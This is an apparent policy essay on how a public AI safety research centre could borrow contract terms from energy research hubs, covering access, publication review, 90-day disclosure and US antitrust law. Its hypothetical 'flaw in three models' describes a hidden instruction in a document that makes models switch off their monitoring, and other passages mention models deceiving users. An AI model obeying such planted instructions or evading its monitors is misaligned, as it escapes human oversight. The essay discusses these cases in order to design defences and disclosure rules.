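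Bargaining probably delays AI researchers' work with willing developers, but developers' unwillingness to give access is often the bigger problem. Outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a proposal for implementing the EU's code of practice on AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to the interface that ordinary customers use. A ready-made contract won't make a developer share training records that it doesn't want outsiders to read.

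Terms agreed in advance would also leave more unsettled in AI than in battery research. JCESR's members could foresee in 2012 that they would exchange materials, data and patents. Developers that sign in 2027 would be promising access to models that don't exist yet. If the agreement promised only "appropriate" access, the parties would have to renegotiate access to every new model.

The 2026 proposals could make that promise more precise. *Expanding External Access* sets out graded access levels for evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes "black-box" access, in which a tester sees only the model's answers, from access to the model's internal workings. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, logs and versions of the model that don't refuse requests.

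A centre could attach deadlines to these categories. Developers might promise black-box access to any new model within a week, and its logs within 30 days if researchers found signs that the model was evading monitoring. The parties could still disagree about whether the signs were strong enough, but they would not have to renegotiate the whole contract.

A safety centre would also need a contact inside each developer to make the terms work. JCESR initially overlooked the need for a manager at each partner institution who could answer questions about its decisions. After its first decisions on budgets and research directions raised many such questions, it set up a panel with a manager from each institution. *Expanding External Access* lists a liaison among the safeguards that other industries use.

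### What developers would gain

A safety centre cannot offer companies anything comparable to JCESR's research money and battery licences. If it finds that a model deceives its users, the developer has to fix the model and may lose customers.

Developers would still benefit from taking part. The centre could warn them of flaws before criminals exploit them, and give them tests they would otherwise have to build alone. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing can also reveal blind spots particular to one company. Whether these benefits are enough to persuade a developer to join depends on what it expects the researchers to find.

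Suppose membership is worth $20 million a year to each developer, and a damaging publication would cost it $200 million. A developer that puts the yearly chance of such a publication at 5% expects to lose $10 million a year, so it should sign. Another developer already knows of serious problems with its models and puts the chance at 20%. It expects to lose $40 million a year, so it should refuse. The centre would then study the safer models and miss the ones that most need attention. Patent pools with equal shares have a similar problem, because the owners of the best patents have the most reason to stay out.

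A developer's refusal would also do more harm than a company's would in an energy hub, because only the developer can supply its unreleased models. Each developer could therefore insist on terms that no battery company would have got.

Developers have recently shown more interest in cooperating. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had spent several weeks discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei has proposed giving embedded evaluators employee-like access, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The talks and the proposal both came soon after the attack on Hugging Face, when developers had an unusually strong reason to look cooperative, so it would be risky to design a centre on the assumption that this interest will last.

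### What researchers could publish

In an energy hub, the research usually uses a company's background IP but isn't about it, so a chemist can publish a result and keep the recipe secret. In AI safety research, researchers study the developer's product itself. A paper on how often a model deceives people is much less useful if researchers can't name the model, and explaining why it deceives them may reveal how the developer trained it. The hubs' compromise between publication and secrecy is therefore harder to reach.

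Some findings are also dangerous to publish. A description of how to make a model help with a biological weapon could do harm even after the developer has fixed that model, because the same method may work on others. These may include models that anyone can download, which developers cannot recall or fix once they are on other people's computers.

A developer could use this danger as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. The terms should leave the decision to a panel of people who don't work for the developer, and let them withhold only details that would help somebody cause harm. Researchers could still report that the flaw exists, how often it occurs and whether the developer has fixed it. Government security experts would be useful on the panel, but they shouldn't control it, since officials may have their own reasons to soften a result.

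Ordinary hub terms therefore do not guarantee the freedom to publish that the argument depends on. Rewritten terms could guarantee it, but each change that helps the researchers gives a worried developer another reason not to sign.

### Why CASL is the closer comparison

JCESR aimed to invent a new battery, so judging a partner's product was not its main task. CASL worked with reactors that its partners already built, fuelled or operated. It needed data from a particular plant, and rival reactor companies sat on its Industry Council. Its explanation of the failed fuel rods at Watts Bar could have embarrassed a supplier, whereas JCESR published no finding of that kind.

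CASL's test stands are also a useful precedent, because they let companies run VERA without sharing their reactor designs with competitors. A safety centre could similarly install its tests on a developer's computers, so that the model's weights stay there. The centre would need to hide the questions from the developer's staff and check that the developer had tested the model it planned to release.

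The comparison still has limits. CASL was mainly testing its own software, VERA, so a wrong prediction usually meant a fault in VERA rather than in the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also require safety information from plant owners whether or not they joined CASL, so the public never depended on CASL's contracts to find out whether a reactor was safe. In the United States, the public might depend on an AI centre's contracts to find out whether an AI system is safe.

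### Judging the hubs' terms separately

An **advance IP plan** carries over well if it covers less than JCESR's did. The U.S. Department of Energy already lets teams leave background IP out of their plans, so a developer could keep every right in its model and give researchers only permission to test it. The most important clause would exclude test results from the developer's confidential information. Without it, a developer could argue that any fact about its confidential model is confidential.

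**Pooled licensing of safety tools.** A safety centre would mostly produce software, such as tests and programs that monitor a model's behaviour. If several institutions wrote parts of it, CASL's single licensing contact would be worth copying. JCESR's pool of background patents would not be worth copying, because the centre could give most of its tools away and would have little income to divide. It would need to restrict only the tools that stop working once developers or attackers have seen them.

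**Membership levels** would let smaller companies take part. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the largest developers share safety information, has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). A cheap affiliate level could give such companies tests, training and published results. Unlike CMI, it should not give all affiliates early notice of inventions or findings, because if 50 of them hear about an unrepaired flaw, one will probably leak it.

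A fixed end date for secrecy is worth keeping, but five years is far too long. A developer may release several generations of models in that time, and customers would learn about a flaw long after they had stopped using the model. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days before they publish, and that is a better starting point. The period should run from the flaw's discovery, as the hubs' period runs from the creation of the data, so that a developer can't extend it by working slowly.

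**Publication review.** The term most worth copying from DOE's model CRADA is the 30-day review, which allows a partner to delay a paper but not veto it. The review would let a developer catch trade secrets and dangerous details. A safety centre should list what counts as proprietary, such as weights and training code, and exclude failure rates. Otherwise, a developer could use the rule on proprietary information to veto a paper. Some developers may reject this arrangement, since METR accepted a stricter condition to get access to GPT-5.

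**Governance seats.** Company seats on JCESR's Governance Committee did little harm, but developers on the board of a safety centre would be helping to supervise research on themselves. An advisory council with published minutes, like CASL's, is safer. Developers could advise on which experiments are feasible and how to protect their model weights, but would have no vote on studies, staff or papers. CMI requires existing members to approve new ones unanimously, which is a particularly bad fit because it would let three developers exclude a fourth.

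### A flaw in three models

A hypothetical example shows how these terms would work together. A national laboratory leads a public centre, and developers A, B and C supply it with models. On 1 March 2028, a university team studying A's logs discovers that a hidden instruction in a long document makes A's unreleased model switch off the program that monitors it. The team then finds that the instruction also works on models from B and C.

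Under hub-style terms with the changes above, the university owns the test it wrote, but nobody owns the finding that the models fail it. If the student who found the flaw and an engineer from A together write a filter against the instruction, the university and A share the copyright. The laboratory can still license the filter to B and C because the members agreed in advance that it would be the single contact. All three developers have signed the same confidentiality agreement, so the centre can warn them at once.

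Now suppose the centre has only a bilateral agreement with each developer. Each agreement requires the centre to keep secret whatever it learns from that developer's confidential records and to get the developer's approval before publishing. The university still owns its test, but it worked out the hidden instruction from A's logs, so the centre needs A's permission to warn the other developers.

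| Date in 2028 | Hub-style terms | Three bilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The centre warns A, B and C | The centre warns A and asks to tell B and C |
| 28 April | The team sends its draft paper to all three | A is still repairing its model |
| 1 May | The developers are reviewing the paper | A agrees, and the centre warns B and C |
| 28 May | The 30-day review ends | The team is still preparing a draft for approval |
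| 30 May | The 90 days end and the team can publish | The team has no date on which it can publish |

During the review, A asks the team to remove a passage about A's training method, and B asks the team to remove the failure rates. Under the hub-style terms, the team has to grant A's request but can refuse B's. The team also leaves out the exact instruction if the independent panel decides that attackers could still use it. If the centre had copied the hubs' five-year rule unchanged, the underlying data could have stayed secret until 1 March 2033.

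Under the bilateral agreements, the team needs approval from three developers. If each has an 80% chance of approving and they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The team could drop a developer that refused, but readers who knew which three companies supplied models could guess which was missing.

Bilateral agreements have some advantages. The centre can start work with one willing developer while the others are still negotiating. Fewer people know about a flaw, which reduces the risk of a leak. Rivals also don't have to deal with each other, so there are fewer antitrust problems.

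Most of the benefit in this example comes from two clauses, one letting the centre warn other affected developers and one letting it publish after 90 days. If each bilateral agreement included both, the dates in the two columns would be nearly the same. A government could therefore offer every developer an identical bilateral contract with those clauses. It would need a joint agreement mainly for the filter, which people from two institutions wrote together.

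### Antitrust limits on joint work

After learning about the flaw, A, B and C might go beyond exchanging repairs and agree to hold back their next models until all three had fixed it. Customers would get safer models, but three competitors would have agreed to restrict what they sell.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies found liable in a private antitrust case normally pay three times the damage they caused.

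The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a contract for joint research or testing. If the participants also notify the government and later lose an antitrust suit, they owe only the actual damages, interest and the winner's legal costs. For $40 million of damage, they would pay about $40 million instead of the usual triple damages of $120 million.

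To get this protection, the centre would have to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of the written agreement, naming the participants and describing their aims. The government would publish a summary within 30 days, and the centre would have to report any change in membership within 90 days. AI organisations already use this procedure. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, filed a notification in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026).

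The Act excludes exchanges of information on prices, sales or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require, and most agreements that restrict the sale of members' own products. Members also generally can't forbid each other to do research elsewhere. Felstead concludes that joint adversarial tests and shared benchmarks would probably be covered, but that an agreement to pause development might not be.

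According to an article in Just Security, the Act rarely helps AI researchers because urgent cooperation often happens without a formal contract. This is a good objection when engineers at two companies need to talk at short notice, but it applies much less to a public centre whose members have already signed a plan. Antitrust law may therefore give developers a reason to prefer hub-style terms to informal contact, though no enforcement agency appears to have said so.

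#### Whether developers need an exemption

Developers' lawyers have been cautious. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum had discussed how to detect "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers, but not how to counter it. In 2024, the government had also withdrawn its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The authors are not neutral, because they helped develop a bill on the subject, but the evidence about distillation came from the Forum's own director, who gave it to Congress.

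Officials think the antitrust problem is smaller. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Lehane said OpenAI didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

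Antitrust enforcers can promise not to sue over honest safety research, but they can't stop a private company from suing. A notification under the 1993 Act reduces the damages such a company could win. The remaining risk is probably acceptable for a centre that only does research and testing, but developers that agree to delay their models would take a much larger legal risk.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed to reduce that risk in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would let developers share information about certain serious AI risks, and agree to delay or limit a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address that risk. A court could still stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks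 overall.

The bill would require the government to keep notices of coordinated delays secret, although it would publish the existence of a joint venture under the 1993 Act. Researchers might therefore never learn that three developers had found a model too dangerous to release. A short public notice without technical details would fix most of this problem.

Critics also fear that an exemption would help the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The bill bans using the exemption for price-fixing or boycotts. That ban covers information sharing but doesn't expressly cover coordinated delays, which are the agreements most likely to hurt a smaller rival.

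*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. It is unclear whether the exemption will survive, so a new centre should plan to work without it.

### Contracts or compulsory access

The strongest reason for requiring access by law is that contracts are voluntary. The developers that sign are those that expect good results, and they can refuse to renew after a bad result. A law can require every frontier developer to admit examiners, and the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require this.

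Legal requirements for AI developers have become more plausible in the United States. Both parties support bills that would require developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president is a Republican, so it is uncertain what can become law.

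One candidate is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original text would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has since outlined a version that would let more protective state laws remain in force.

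Defenders of contracts can reply that a law secures only the access it lists, so Congress would have to describe that access before anyone knew what the next models could do. A developer might also help less if it were compelled than if it were willing, and a regulator's right of inspection would not by itself let a university study the model or publish anything. *Expanding External Access* warns that wider access could strain a developer's staff and, though this is unlikely, lead to leaks of proprietary information.

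These objections show that compulsory access would be a poor substitute for joint research. Contracts may not be able to replace compulsory access, though, because a developer that refuses to sign gives the public neither its model nor its engineers' help.

The two also work better together. In the earlier example, the developer that knew of serious problems stayed out because it expected damaging findings to cost it $40 million a year if it joined. If the law required independent tests and publication of the failure rates, the developer would bear most of that cost whether or not it joined the centre. Joining would still bring $20 million in benefits, so the developer with the worst model would have a reason to sign.
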